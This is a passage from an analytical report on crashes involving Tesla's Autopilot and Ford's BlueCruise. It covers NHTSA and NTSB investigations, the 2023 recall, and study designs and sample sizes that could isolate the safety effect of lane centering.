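That left 467 crashes in the first three groups. The car left its lane or the road in 256 of them (55%), so crashes directly relevant to steering outnumber the frontal ones. Lane and road departures made up 43% of these crashes in the earlier period and 69% in the later one. The earlier figure may be low because the investigation began with frontal crashes, whereas the later crashes came from reports that carmakers must file.

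However, the frontal crashes did far more harm. In the earlier period, the 143 frontal crashes killed 10 people and injured 49, while the 108 lane and road departures killed nobody and injured four.

### Frontal crashes

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard before impact.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
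|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 145 metres. The drivers on the Swedish test track had only about three seconds, and most of them avoided the object. NHTSA also had records of what drivers did in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the same was true of steering.

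These percentages cover only crashes, so they don't describe Autopilot users in general. Drivers who saw the hazard in time usually avoided it, so they aren't in the data. The closing document also defines the frontal group as crashes that an attentive driver had time to avoid or make less severe, so the long viewing times partly reflect how investigators chose the cases.

Most of these drivers were probably not paying enough attention, but some might also have looked away with cruise control alone or while driving manually. To find out how much Autosteer contributed to their inattention, NHTSA would have needed similar data on Teslas using only cruise control.

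By the time NHTSA upgraded its Autopilot inquiry in 2022, it had found that drivers in many of the crashes were holding the wheel, as Tesla requires, but did nothing to avoid the collision, according to Fortune (2022). On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact.

### Crashes that involve the steering

The 111 crashes in which drivers accidentally cancelled Autosteer are the clearest evidence that continuous steering can itself cause crashes. After the cancellation, cruise control keeps the car at speed but nobody is steering, so the car drifts out of its lane.

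With lane keeping assistance alone, the driver is already steering, so there is no handover of control to miss. Some of the drivers who crashed after Autosteer switched off might still have drifted off the road if they had been steering all along, since NHTSA blames inattention as well as the system's design. Lane keeping assistance might also have corrected some of these drifts, but NHTSA published no figures on how many of the cars had it turned on.

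The 145 low-traction crashes are harder to interpret. The car lost its grip, typically on a wet road, and usually left the lane almost at once. Tesla advises against using Autosteer in such conditions. Lane keeping assistance can do little for a sliding car, and manual drivers also lose control on wet roads. Someone steering by hand might have felt the tyres losing grip and slowed down. But the car's speed when it reached the water also matters, and cruise control was holding that speed. These crashes could therefore be due to the steering, the cruise control, the weather or all three.

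None of the 13 fatal crashes in the three main groups was a lane or road departure, but four other fatal crashes had too little information to classify. More recently, departures with driver assistance on have killed people. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, matched an April 2025 death in Missouri to a report that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. A Model Y had left the interstate at 73 mph and hit a guardrail. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes another Tesla that crossed the median of Route 55 and killed a man.

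Tesla blacked out the details in both reports. The federal reporting rules count a system as in use if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash, so outsiders cannot tell whether Autosteer steered the Missouri car off the road, switched off after the driver nudged the wheel, or had already returned control to the driver.

### Autopilot and other makers' systems

NHTSA also tested other carmakers' partial automation and asked them for data. It called Autopilot an "industry outlier" because Tesla combined weak checks on the driver with a permissive system. Autopilot was easy to turn on, worked away from highways, and resisted drivers who tried to steer. NHTSA argued that this resistance discouraged drivers from taking part in the steering, and that the name encouraged them to trust the system too much. In its closing document, NHTSA described the result as a "critical safety gap"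 between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

This was a comparison of designs, not crash rates. Teslas can alert the company to a crash automatically, while most other makers learn of crashes mainly when customers file claims, so Tesla would report more crashes even if its cars had no more of them. NHTSA said that this did not fully explain the difference in reports, which hints that Autopilot's record really was worse. But the agency published no crash rates per mile for the systems and relied partly on how individual crashes happened.

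### The December 2023 recall

Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its American cars with Autopilot on 12 December 2023 and changed their software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists five changes.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers may not realise that Autosteer is off | An optional one-press setting, on which an accidental override also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
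| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls, such as lights |
| Drivers may stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers may stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

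Only the one-press setting addresses accidental cancellations. Owners of recalled cars had to select it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could turn it off while driving. None of the five changes addresses slippery roads. Tesla released a separate update to reduce hydroplaning crashes, and NHTSA asked why the recall did not include it.

By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). On the day it closed EA22-002, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the software worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes after the update, early test results and the optional setting among the reasons for the inquiry. With the cabin camera covered, the testers had found no difference in when the warnings began.

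NHTSA had identified 20 crashes in updated cars: 9 frontal, 6 on slippery roads and 5 after an accidental cancellation. The mix was nearly identical among the 467 earlier crashes. The recall evidently did not eliminate any of the three types, but these numbers can't show that it failed, because the mix would also have stayed the same if the update had halved all three.

To judge the update's effect, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update, and for mileage with Autopilot off. Tesla's first response arrived in July 2024. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for the whole response, so none of it is public. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Koopman doubted that the changes were based on much analysis.

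The inquiry still seems to be open. *NHTSA Investigations*, a list kept by a recall-checking website, showed it as open in April 2026, and no news of its closure had appeared by early December.

Late reports may complicate any count of crashes after the recall, because a low monthly count could reflect reports that haven't arrived yet. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting because some reports had arrived late, several of them in a single batch. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

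### Two fatal crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates far fewer crashes but reconstructs them in much more detail. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at night while BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, was steering in hands-free mode. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered away before impact.

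In San Antonio, the Ford was travelling at about 75 mph when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. A Chevrolet ahead of the Ford had swerved around the Honda moments earlier, much as the lead vehicle did in the Swedish test-track experiments.

The reconstruction explains why every safeguard failed:

- Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, to avoid braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not mention this.
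- Ford told investigators that it would not expect automatic emergency braking of this generation to be certain enough to act in such conditions.
- The driver-monitoring camera gave a warning only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a brief glance at the road restarted the count. The driver kept looking away, probably at the navigation screen, with only short glances ahead.

Crash investigations reveal details that crash counts would not. They also show that a camera watching the driver's eyes, which earlier Autopilot lacked, may not be enough if a driver can satisfy it with quick glances.

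The Philadelphia crash killed two people. The Ford was traveling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and its driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. NTSB found that the driver-monitoring camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight.

In both cases, the NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted because of relying too much on the automation. That is plausible, but even a detailed reconstruction cannot show what the driver would have done without BlueCruise. The San Antonio driver might have used the navigation screen anyway, although steering by hand would have given the driver a reason to look up for longer. The Philadelphia driver might have crashed sooner without lane centering, or might have noticed the stopped cars. The two crashes also cannot separate the effect of steering from that of speed control, because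 the cruise control would not have responded to the stationary Honda with or without lane centering.

The NTSB also found that Ford's wireless data did not include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment, and that carmakers differ in how they learn of crashes and how many they report. A low crash count for a Ford system is therefore weak evidence that it is safer than Tesla's.

### The missing comparison

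A collection of crashes that happened with Autopilot on leaves out the crashes Autopilot prevented, because nobody files a report when Autosteer corrects a drift that the driver has not noticed.

Investigations of crashes that happened with lane centering on can't by themselves show whether it raises or lowers the number of crashes, because they don't show how many would have happened without it. Suppose investigators find 50 road departures with the system on, many involving drivers who weren't watching the road. The system halved the number if the same drivers would have had 100 on the same trips without it, but doubled it if they would have had 25.

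Individual investigation files can still show that the system contributed to a crash, as with the accidental cancellations. Enough such cases establish that lane centering causes some crashes, but its net effect also depends on how many it prevents.

The 165 crashes that NHTSA set aside because another vehicle was at fault could substitute for mileage, as hits from behind do in the PARTS studies. Researchers would also need matching counts for Teslas driven on similar roads with Autopilot off, sorted by the same rules, but NHTSA has not published any.

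### What a defect finding requires

NHTSA did not need to show that Autopilot increased the total number of crashes. It tells car owners that a manufacturer must fix a car that "creates an unreasonable risk to safety" or fails to meet minimum standards. An airbag that saves many lives but sometimes sprays metal fragments at the driver is still defective, because a better airbag would save those lives without spraying fragments.

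The agency reasoned in a similar way about Autopilot. It found a pattern of crashes that attentive drivers could have avoided, misuse that Tesla could have foreseen, and systems from other makers that kept drivers more involved. The relevant alternative was therefore Autopilot with stronger safeguards, not the same Tesla with only lane keeping assistance. Autopilot could have needed a recall even if it prevented more crashes than it caused.

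NHTSA also weighs how serious the danger is. In July 2026, it closed a separate inquiry into Teslas that slowed suddenly at speed with nothing ahead of them, partly because of a "low demonstrated hazard". NHTSA added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

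## Which study designs could separate the system from its users?

A randomised trial would best separate the system's effect from that of its users, because chance rather than the driver would decide who gets lane centering. Nobody appears to have run one that counted crashes. The best existing natural experiment is probably Tesla's withdrawal of Autosteer from new North American cars in January 2026, since those cars kept adaptive cruise control and almost certainly lane keeping assistance.

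### Assigning lane centering by lottery

A carmaker could recruit owners whose cars support lane centering and use software to turn it on in a randomly chosen half of the cars. Every car would keep lane keeping assistance, automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. After a year or more, researchers would compare crashes in the two groups. Random assignment would spread cautious drivers, motorway commuters and habitual texters about evenly between the groups, even if nobody had measured those traits.

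The comparison has to include every car, even those whose owners never use lane centering. Suppose the system has no effect and each group has 10 crashes per 1,000 cars. In the group with lane centering, the half of owners who use it drive more carefully and have 8 crashes per 1,000 cars, while the other half have 12. Comparing only the users with the control group would show 20% fewer crashes, but only because the more careful drivers chose to use the system.

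The design assumes that the groups stay comparable after the lottery. They would not if many owners in the control group subscribed to another lane centering system, or if control owners left the trial more often than owners in the other group. Researchers would also have to identify crashes the same way in both groups, preferably from police reports or insurance claims, because a carmaker's alerts may miss more crashes in one mode than in the other.

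People may also drive further if lane centering makes motorways less tiring. Suppose a car covers 10,000 miles a year at 0.5 crashes per million miles, and lane centering leads its owner to add 1,000 motorway miles at 0.3 crashes per million. The crash rate per mile falls by about 4%, although no mile has become safer, and the number of crashes per car rises by 6%. A trial should therefore report crashes both per mile and per car.

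*Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers* notes that randomised trials are rare in traffic safety. Field trials of driver assistance are usually too small to record enough crashes to analyse. NHTSA followed 169 drivers of 150 heavy lorries for a year, all with collision avoidance systems. The lorries covered more than 3 million miles without a rear-end crash of the kind the systems should prevent, according to Transport Topics' *Collision Avoidance Systems Succeed in NHTSA Field Test*. The trial had no matching group of unequipped lorries, so it is weak evidence of how many crashes the systems prevented.

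Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting events that are more common than crashes, such as activations of automatic emergency braking, but these may not change by the same amount as crashes. Tesla reports 74% to 84% fewer activations with FSD than in manual driving, depending on the type of road, but only 40% to 69% fewer major collisions.

Tesla has also tested FSD on fixed routes in six European cities, so drivers could not choose easy roads. It reports no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 tests of features such as roundabouts and pedestrian crossings. The tests are useful evidence of what the software can do, but they do not compare the crash risk of ordinary owners with and without continuous steering.

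### Random offers of a free trial

Carmakers may find it easier to offer lane centering than to withhold it. They could choose owners at random, offer them a free trial and let everyone else pay as usual. Some people would ignore the offer, and some in the other group would subscribe anyway, but the offer should still raise use in one group. The effect of use is then:

effect of use = difference in crash rate / difference in use

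If owners who receive the offer use lane centering for 30% of their motorway miles and owners who don't use it for 10%, the difference in use is 0.20. If the first group has 0.49 crashes per million miles and the second has 0.50, the difference in crash rates is −0.01. Dividing −0.01 by 0.20 gives −0.05, or 0.05 fewer crashes per million miles that the offer moved from lane keeping assistance to lane centering. If those miles would otherwise have had the average rate of 0.50, lane centering prevented 10% of their crashes.

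Economists call this an instrumental variable estimate. It relies on the assumptions that the offer affects crashes only through the miles driven with the system on, and that the offer doesn't lead anyone to use the system less. The result applies only to people whose use the offer changed.

Lane centering could easily violate the main assumption, because drivers may learn habits with the system on and keep them when it is off. Suppose owners with the offer get used to handling their phones, and this raises their crash rate on the other 70% of their miles by 2%, from 0.50 to 0.51. Their overall rate then rises by 0.007, and the difference between the groups shrinks from −0.01 to −0.003. Dividing by 0.20 now gives −0.015, or a 3% reduction instead of 10%, because the formula wrongly attributes the extra crashes with the system off to the miles driven with it on.

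The difference of −0.003, before division, would still be a valid estimate of the offer's overall effect on crashes. Researchers should report it first, because dividing by a small difference in use also magnifies any error.

Stumpf reports in *Tesla Removes Autosteer From All Model 3 And Model Y Trims* that Tesla gives new buyers a 30-day trial of FSD. Every new car comes with the trial, so there is no comparison group, but Tesla could create one by delaying the trial for a random half of buyers. Thirty days may be too short, since two of the three groups in the Volvo trial became more distracted with Pilot Assist only after the first two weeks. The experiment would also measure the effect of FSD as a whole, not of lane centering alone.

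### Alternating periods for the same drivers

Software could instead switch lane centering on and off in the same cars, perhaps for three months at a time, with half the cars, chosen at random, starting with it on. Researchers would compare each driver's crashes when the system was available with the same driver's crashes when it wasn't. Differences between drivers in age, temperament and commute would mostly cancel out, and the split start would balance the seasons.

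Comparing the same drivers during periods with and without lane centering works only if one period does not affect the next. If drivers pick up a phone habit while they have lane centering and keep it afterwards, some of the harm will occur in the periods without it, and the system will look safer than it is. Leaving out the first few weeks after each switch would help only if the habits fade that quickly. Short periods would make the problem worse and might end before drivers had got used to the system.

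A smaller problem is that a car wrecked in one period provides no data for later ones, much as cars destroyed before October 2015 never reached the "after" side of NHTSA's Autosteer comparison. Randomising the order of the settings largely prevents this from favouring one of them.

Scanlon and colleagues used the same principle in a simulator experiment, and NHTSA plans to use it in a road study of lane warning and lane keeping. Neither study is large enough to measure crashes.

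Owners can start and stop monthly FSD subscriptions, so the same driver may have months with and without the system, but the owners choose the months. If someone subscribes for a long summer trip, comparing that month with a month of commuting would mostly measure the effect of the trip.

### Comparing a crash with an earlier trip

A case-crossover study looks only at drivers who crashed. It compares whether the system was on at the time of the crash with whether it was on when the same driver last passed that spot without crashing. This removes the effect of any trait that stays fixed, such as age or sex, even if nobody recorded it. Maclure developed the method in 1991, according to *Medication use and the risk of motor vehicle collision*.

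To isolate the steering, researchers could use only pairs of trips in which adaptive cruise control was on both times and lane keeping assistance was enabled. In this invented example, 400 crashes meet those conditions:

| | Lane centering on during the earlier trip | Lane centering off during the earlier trip |
|---|---|---|
| On at the crash | 50 | 60 |
| Off at the crash | 40 | 250 |

As *Prescription medicine use by pedestrians* explains, only pairs that differ contribute to the analysis, so the 300 pairs in which the setting was the same both times are left out. Lane centering was on only at the crash in 60 pairs and only on the earlier trip in 40, so the odds ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. With counts this small, the 95% interval is about 1.0 to 2.2. The crashes would only weakly suggest that lane centering raises the risk, because the low end of the interval is close to 1, which would mean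 no effect.

The method assumes that nothing else changed between the two trips that affects both the setting and the chance of a crash. Rain could affect both. If 10 of the 40 drivers had switched lane centering off because it was raining, and crashed because of the rain, leaving out their pairs would raise the ratio to 60/30, or 2.0. Tiredness could cause the opposite error if drivers switch the system on when they feel sleepy. Matching the trips for weather, traffic and time of day would help with rain, but cars rarely record how tired the driver is.

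Growing use of lane centering would also bias the result. The crash always comes after the comparison trip, so if drivers use lane centering more each month, it will be on more often at the crash even if it is harmless. Researchers can measure this trend in pairs of trips by drivers who did not crash. Suppose that, among the pairs where lane centering was on during only one trip, it was the later trip in 55 and the earlier trip in 45. The trend alone would then produce a ratio of 1.22, and dividing the crash drivers' ratio of 1.5 by 1.22 would give an adjusted ratio of 1.23.

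Drivers often take over just before impact, so the study also needs a rule for when to read the setting. If researchers read it at the same point on the road both times, say half a mile before the crash site, a crash that follows a last-second takeover would still count as lane centering. They should fix that distance in advance. *A case-crossover study of alcohol consumption* instead followed a convention of choosing the time window that gives the largest relative risk. For lane centering, where the direction of the effect is in dispute, that convention would bias the result toward finding harm.

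Crash researchers have long used case-crossover studies. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting medical research, uses one as its example of a well-described design. That study compared drivers' phone use just before a crash with their phone use on drives in the previous week. No published study seems to have applied the method to lane centering.

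Case-crossover results can differ sharply from those of a comparison between people. *A comparison of pharmacoepidemiological study designs* analysed the same population both ways. When drivers who crashed were compared with other people, anti-anxiety drugs were linked to 1.54 times the odds of a crash, and a common group of antidepressants to 2.03 times. The case-crossover odds ratios were 0.95 and 1.00. People who take these drugs may differ from people who don't, and the same concern applies to people who buy lane centering. But a case-crossover study can miss the effect of something people use all the time, and a commuter who has lane centering on every day would add no information to it.

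### Rollouts at different times

Carmakers rarely give every car a feature at once. For example, General Motors' Super Cruise works only on mapped roads, so when the company adds a road to the map, drivers with Super Cruise gain lane centering there. Researchers can then compare the change in crashes on that road among cars with the system to the change among similar cars without it, a method called difference in differences.

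Suppose the crash rate on newly mapped roads falls 10% for cars with the system, from 0.50 to 0.45 per million miles, and 5% for cars without it, from 0.60 to 0.57. Dividing 0.90 by 0.95 gives 0.947, so the expansion is associated with about 5% fewer crashes. The groups' different starting rates do not matter as long as both rates would have changed by the same proportion without the expansion.

That assumption would fail if the carmaker improved its braking software in the same update, or if drivers with the system changed their routes to use the new roads. Roads that were already on the map provide a check. If cars with the system also improved by an extra 5% there, the map was not the reason. If the cars already had hands-on lane centering on the new roads, the study would measure only the effect of letting go of the wheel.

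The order of a rollout can also bias the comparison. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) warns that early rollouts may favour easier roads, better weather or more attentive users. NHTSA analysed Tesla's 2015 Autosteer rollout without a control group.

In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2024) made fuller use of staggered timing, but they studied a bundle of emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, lane departure warning and blind spot systems rather than lane centering. Carmakers added the bundle to different trims (versions of the same model) in different years. For example, the top trim of the Acura MDX received it for 2015 and the middle trim for 2018, while the base trim went without it. Using police-reported accidents in Texas from 2010 to 2018, they estimated that the bundle prevented 57% of accidents and 66% of fatal accidents.

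Their method assumes that people who bought a trim in the year it gained the bundle were no more careful than those who bought it in other years. They tested this assumption on the model years before the bundle arrived, when it should have had no effect. They also point out that unequipped cars benefit when equipped cars avoid hitting them, which makes any such system look less effective than it is. A randomised trial would have the same problem, but the problem would be small while few cars take part.

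The 57% is still hard to believe. Cicchino cites studies in which emergency braking prevented up to half of rear-end crashes and lane keeping assistance had more modest effects, and many accidents are not of a kind that either system addresses. The figure may be too high because the published equation has no term for the number of cars on the road. The newest model year of a trim has had less time to sell, so fewer of its cars are on the road and able to crash. Maheshri and colleagues deliberately left out mileage because the bundle might change how far people drive, but that doesn't justify leaving out the number of cars.

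### Tesla's withdrawal of Autosteer

On 22 January 2026, Tesla stopped including Autosteer as standard on new cars in the United States and Canada, according to CBT News' *Tesla restructures Autopilot features, expands subscription model*. Buyers still get adaptive cruise control, but must subscribe to FSD for $99 a month for continuous steering. Tesla had already left Autosteer off the new Standard trims of the Model 3 and Model Y in October 2025. Existing owners kept the features they had bought, Carscoops reports.

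A Model Y ordered in early January has lane centering, and one ordered a month later does not unless its owner subscribes. Both have adaptive cruise control. If both also have lane keeping assistance, comparing their crashes nearly isolates the effect of lane centering.

#### Which lane functions remained

News reports confuse this point by using feature names loosely. Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States* states that new Teslas will not have "lane keeping assistance", but it uses the term for Autosteer. EVXL's *Tesla vs. Toyota* (2026) lists automatic emergency braking, forward collision warning and lane departure warning as still standard, but does not mention corrective steering.

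Tesla's documents suggest that corrective steering stayed. Tesla counts Lane Departure Avoidance, which steers the car back into its lane, among its active safety features. On an Australian page, Tesla describes these features as standard on all its cars built after September 2014, though specific features vary by region and trim. In the Canadian Model Y manual, Tesla lists the warning and the corrective steering as two settings of one function, so a car with one very probably has the other. The manual also describes an emergency version that steers between 30 and 90 mph when the car is about to leave the road or hit a vehicle in another lane. The manual does not mention trims, so researchers should still confirm each car's equipment.

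They should also confirm the date, because when Stumpf checked Tesla's website, a comparison page still listed Autosteer on most trims, while the order page did not.

#### A control group in the same showroom

The January change has two advantages as an experiment. Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* reports that it took effect immediately, so most people who ordered the week before probably did not know it was coming. Tesla's motive also seems to have been commercial. *Tesla Gutted Autopilot In Affordable Models To Attract More FSD Buyers* (Stumpf, 2025) reports a YouTuber's account that the October removal was meant to sell more FSD. If so, Tesla did not time the change according to how safely its buyers drive.

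The October change is much weaker on its own. Dnistran (2025) reports in *Standard Model Y and Model 3* that the Standard trims cost $5,000 to $5,500 less than the others and lost many features besides Autosteer, including FM radio. People who choose the cheaper car may differ in age, income and where they drive. But the Standard trims make a useful control group for the January change, because they had no Autosteer before or after it.

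| New Model 3 and Model Y | Ordered October 2025 to 21 January 2026 | Ordered from 22 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher trims, US and Canada | Autosteer included | Not included |
| Standard trims, US and Canada | Not included | Not included |
| Europe | Basic Autopilot included | Basic Autopilot included |

Researchers could follow all the North American cars over the same months of 2026, so that they face the same weather. If later cars had more road departures per mile than earlier ones, by 8% among higher-trim cars and 3% among Standard cars, the loss of Autosteer would account for an increase of about 5% (1.08/1.03 = 1.05). This assumes that any other change in Tesla's buyers that January was the same for both kinds of trim.

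That could be wrong, because after January someone who wanted free lane centering had a new reason to avoid a higher trim but not a Standard Tesla. They could get it on a Toyota Corolla instead. Limiting the study to orders placed within a few weeks of the change would reduce this problem. Teslas in Europe provide another control group, though roads and crash records differ there.

#### Subscriptions and new software

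About 12% of Tesla customers pay for FSD, according to CBT News, and the withdrawal of Autosteer gives more of them a reason to. If the share among higher-trim buyers rose from 12% to 30%, 70% of the later cars would have no lane centering and 18% would have owners who had replaced Autosteer with FSD. If those owners used FSD for half their highway miles and it prevented 45% of highway crashes while on, as Tesla's figures would imply if drivers' choices played no part, the later group would have about 4% fewer highway crashes for that reason alone. This distortion matters because, by the earlier formula for equipped cars, an Autosteer that halved crashes while in use might change the total by only 7.5%.

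Leaving out the subscribers would make the comparison worse. They probably drive most on motorways, and researchers could not identify similar drivers in the earlier group, who had Autosteer for free and did not need to subscribe. The sound approach is to compare all buyers by order date and report the result as the effect of the whole change. Using the Standard trims as a comparison would not correct for the extra subscribers, because buyers of those trims lost nothing in January.

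Researchers can drop each car's first 30 days, when its owner may be trying FSD. They should also treat orders from before mid-February separately, because buyers could purchase FSD outright for $8,000 until then. They should exclude the Model S, the Model X and the top Cybertruck because those include FSD.

Software from September 2026 is a bigger obstacle. According to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving*, FSD can switch itself on while a person is driving if a collision is imminent and braking may not be enough. It may also do so if the driver is badly distracted or has cancelled FSD by accident. Notebookcheck reports that the feature works below 85 mph on divided highways, where lane centering is used most, and that the car then continues driving itself. If cars without a subscription receive this feature, the group without lane centering will have continuous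 steering when a collision is imminent. If only subscribers receive it, FSD's influence on the comparison will grow. Either way, the cleanest data cover the roughly eight months from late January to September 2026.

Nobody appears to have published a crash comparison based on the withdrawal.

### Crashes that lane centering cannot affect

Any of these designs could leave differences between the groups that are unrelated to steering. Researchers can look for such differences by running the same analysis on crashes that lane centering should not affect, such as scrapes in car parks. Cicchino did this kind of check with Nissan Rogues on slow roads.

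Suppose that, after Tesla's withdrawal of Autosteer, cars without it have 12% more road departures on motorways and 9% more car-park scrapes than cars with it. Autosteer cannot explain the scrapes, so the buyers, their mileage or the crash records must differ. Dividing 1.12 by 1.09 corrects for this difference and leaves a ratio of 1.03, or about 3% more road departures. The correction is right only if the hidden difference affects both kinds of crash by the same proportion. It also widens the confidence interval, because the number of scrapes varies by chance too.

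The same check can show whether drivers in a case-crossover study choose when to use the system. Lane centering should not affect whether another driver hits a car waiting in a queue. If lane centering was on only at the time of such a crash in 30 pairs and only on the earlier trip in 45, the ratio would be 0.67, which would suggest that drivers tend to have it off in the conditions where crashes happen. Dividing the earlier ratio of 1.5 by 0.67 would raise it to 2.25.

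In a randomised trial, the two groups should have about the same number of such crashes. A large difference would mean that something had gone wrong with the random assignment, the mileage or the reporting.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. Drivers who are often sleepy on motorways might drift out of their lanes more without scraping more pillars, so two groups with equal numbers of scrapes could still differ in sleepiness. The control crashes also have to be unaffected by lane centering, so hits from behind would be a poor choice if it changed how suddenly drivers brake.

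### Is it ethical to randomise?

A trial is usually considered ethical only if there is real uncertainty about which option is better, and the crash evidence on lane centering leaves that uncertain. Carmakers sell cars with and without lane centering, so neither group in the trial would face a risk that ordinary customers don't already take. Both groups would keep emergency braking and lane keeping assistance.

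The trial's risk to other road users is harder to justify, because they cannot consent to it. But they already share the road with both kinds of car, and without a trial nobody will find out which kind endangers them more. To protect them, an independent board should review crashes in both groups as they happen and stop the trial if one setting proves clearly more dangerous.

Since January 2026, Tesla has had an easy way to run a randomized trial: it could offer Autosteer free to a random half of willing owners whose new cars came without it. The software already runs on older cars. This design would avoid taking the feature away from people who paid for it, which would be unfair and attract few volunteers. The volunteers might be more careful than other owners. That would not bias the comparison, since both groups would be volunteers, but it could limit how far the result applies.

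Tesla changed the equipment of all its new mainstream cars in two countries at once. If it had phased in the change over a few months and used a lottery to decide which buyers lost Autosteer first, it would have had a randomized trial at almost no cost. Buyers might have resented the lottery, but all of them lost Autosteer under the actual change too.

The larger obstacle is that only the manufacturer can easily switch the feature on and off, and a company that advertises its system as safer has little to gain from a trial that might show the opposite. Companies with large fleets might be more willing, because their insurance costs depend on crashes and their drivers seldom choose the equipment. They would still need the manufacturer to provide the switch, and employees would have to be free to refuse.

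### Ranking the designs

The order below reflects how well each design separates the system from its users, not how easy it would be to carry out.

| Rank | Design | What it measures | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random assignment | Having lane centering, including habits that carry over to manual driving | Carmaker, or a fleet with its help |
| 2 | Random free trials | The offer; also use, if habits do not carry over | Carmaker |
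| 3 | Alternating periods in random order | Having it this month rather than last | Carmaker, or a fleet with its help |
| 4 | Tesla's January 2026 withdrawal | Losing free Autosteer, with some owners moving to FSD | Anyone with crash, mileage and equipment records |
| 5 | Case-crossover | Having the system on at that moment | Anyone with the cars' driving logs |
| 6 | Map expansions and other rollouts | Gaining the system on new roads or in new cars | Anyone with crash, mileage and equipment records |

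Random free trials rank above alternating periods because they give a valid estimate of the overall effect of offering the system, even if drivers change their habits. With alternating periods, habits carried over from one period bias every comparison with the next. The withdrawal of Autosteer ranks fourth because Tesla, not the driver, decided when it happened. Case-crossover studies remove fixed differences between people very well, but they can't remove the bias that arises when drivers switch the system on or off as conditions change. That bias is also the main weakness of Tesla's own figures. Map expansions could rank higher if the carmaker changed nothing else at the same time.

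For a first study, ease matters more. A case-crossover analysis needs no new cars or drivers, and no permission except access to logs. It also measures the system's effect only while the system is steering, so low use would not dilute the effect as it would in the withdrawal study. Running both studies would also help explain any disagreement between them. If lane centering seemed to reduce crashes while steering, but cars that had it crashed just as often overall, low use could be the reason, or drivers might be developing bad habits that persist when they steer themselves. A randomised trial large enough to count crashes with the system off could distinguish between these explanations.

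## How many miles and which records would settle it?

To detect a 20% difference in airbag crashes, researchers would need roughly 440 million miles with lane centering and as many with lane keeping assistance alone. Teslas in North America cover that distance in under a week, going by the mileage in Tesla's European application. The records are harder to obtain because no public source both shows which system was steering on each mile and counts crashes the same way whether lane centering was on or off.

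### How many crashes a study needs

Suppose two groups of cars drive the same number of miles, and r is the true rate ratio between them. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a two-sided test (one that can find benefit or harm) at the 5% significance level. The comparison group must then have about this many crashes:

7.85 × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)²

The (ln r)² term reflects the size of the effect, so halving a small effect roughly quadruples the number of crashes needed. The 1 + 1/r term allows for chance variation in both groups' crash counts. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

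To detect a 20% reduction, r is 0.8 and the formula gives 7.85 × 2.25 / 0.0498, or about 355 crashes. At 0.8 airbag crashes per million miles, close to the rate NHTSA calculated for Teslas after Autosteer, each group would need about 440 million miles. Detecting a 10% reduction would take about 1,500 crashes and 1.9 billion miles per group.

Deaths are much rarer. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2026), an American campaign group, cites federal data showing 39,254 road deaths, apparently for 2024. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so the rate is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

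| Reduction while lane centering is on | Share of driving with it on | Reduction in the group's total | Crashes or deaths needed in the comparison group | Miles per group, airbag crashes | Miles per group, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 49 | 61 million | 4 billion |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 355 | 440 million | 30 billion |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 1,493 | 1.9 billion | 125 billion |
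| 50% | 30% | 15% | 647 | 810 million | 54 billion |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 4,232 | 5.3 billion | 360 billion |
| 10% | 30% | 3% | 17,184 | 21 billion | 1.4 trillion |

Teslas had driven about 8.2 billion miles with FSD by February 2026, a little more than a quarter of the 30 billion needed to detect a 20% reduction in deaths. The requirement is probably higher, because new cars and motorways both have lower death rates than the national average, and because the formula treats each death as a separate event even though some crashes kill several people.

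The last three rows apply to a randomised trial that counts all relevant crashes, including those with the system off. They assume that the 30% of driving with the system on would have 30% of the crashes if the system had no effect. Low use dilutes the effect, so detecting a 20% reduction takes about 12 times as many miles.

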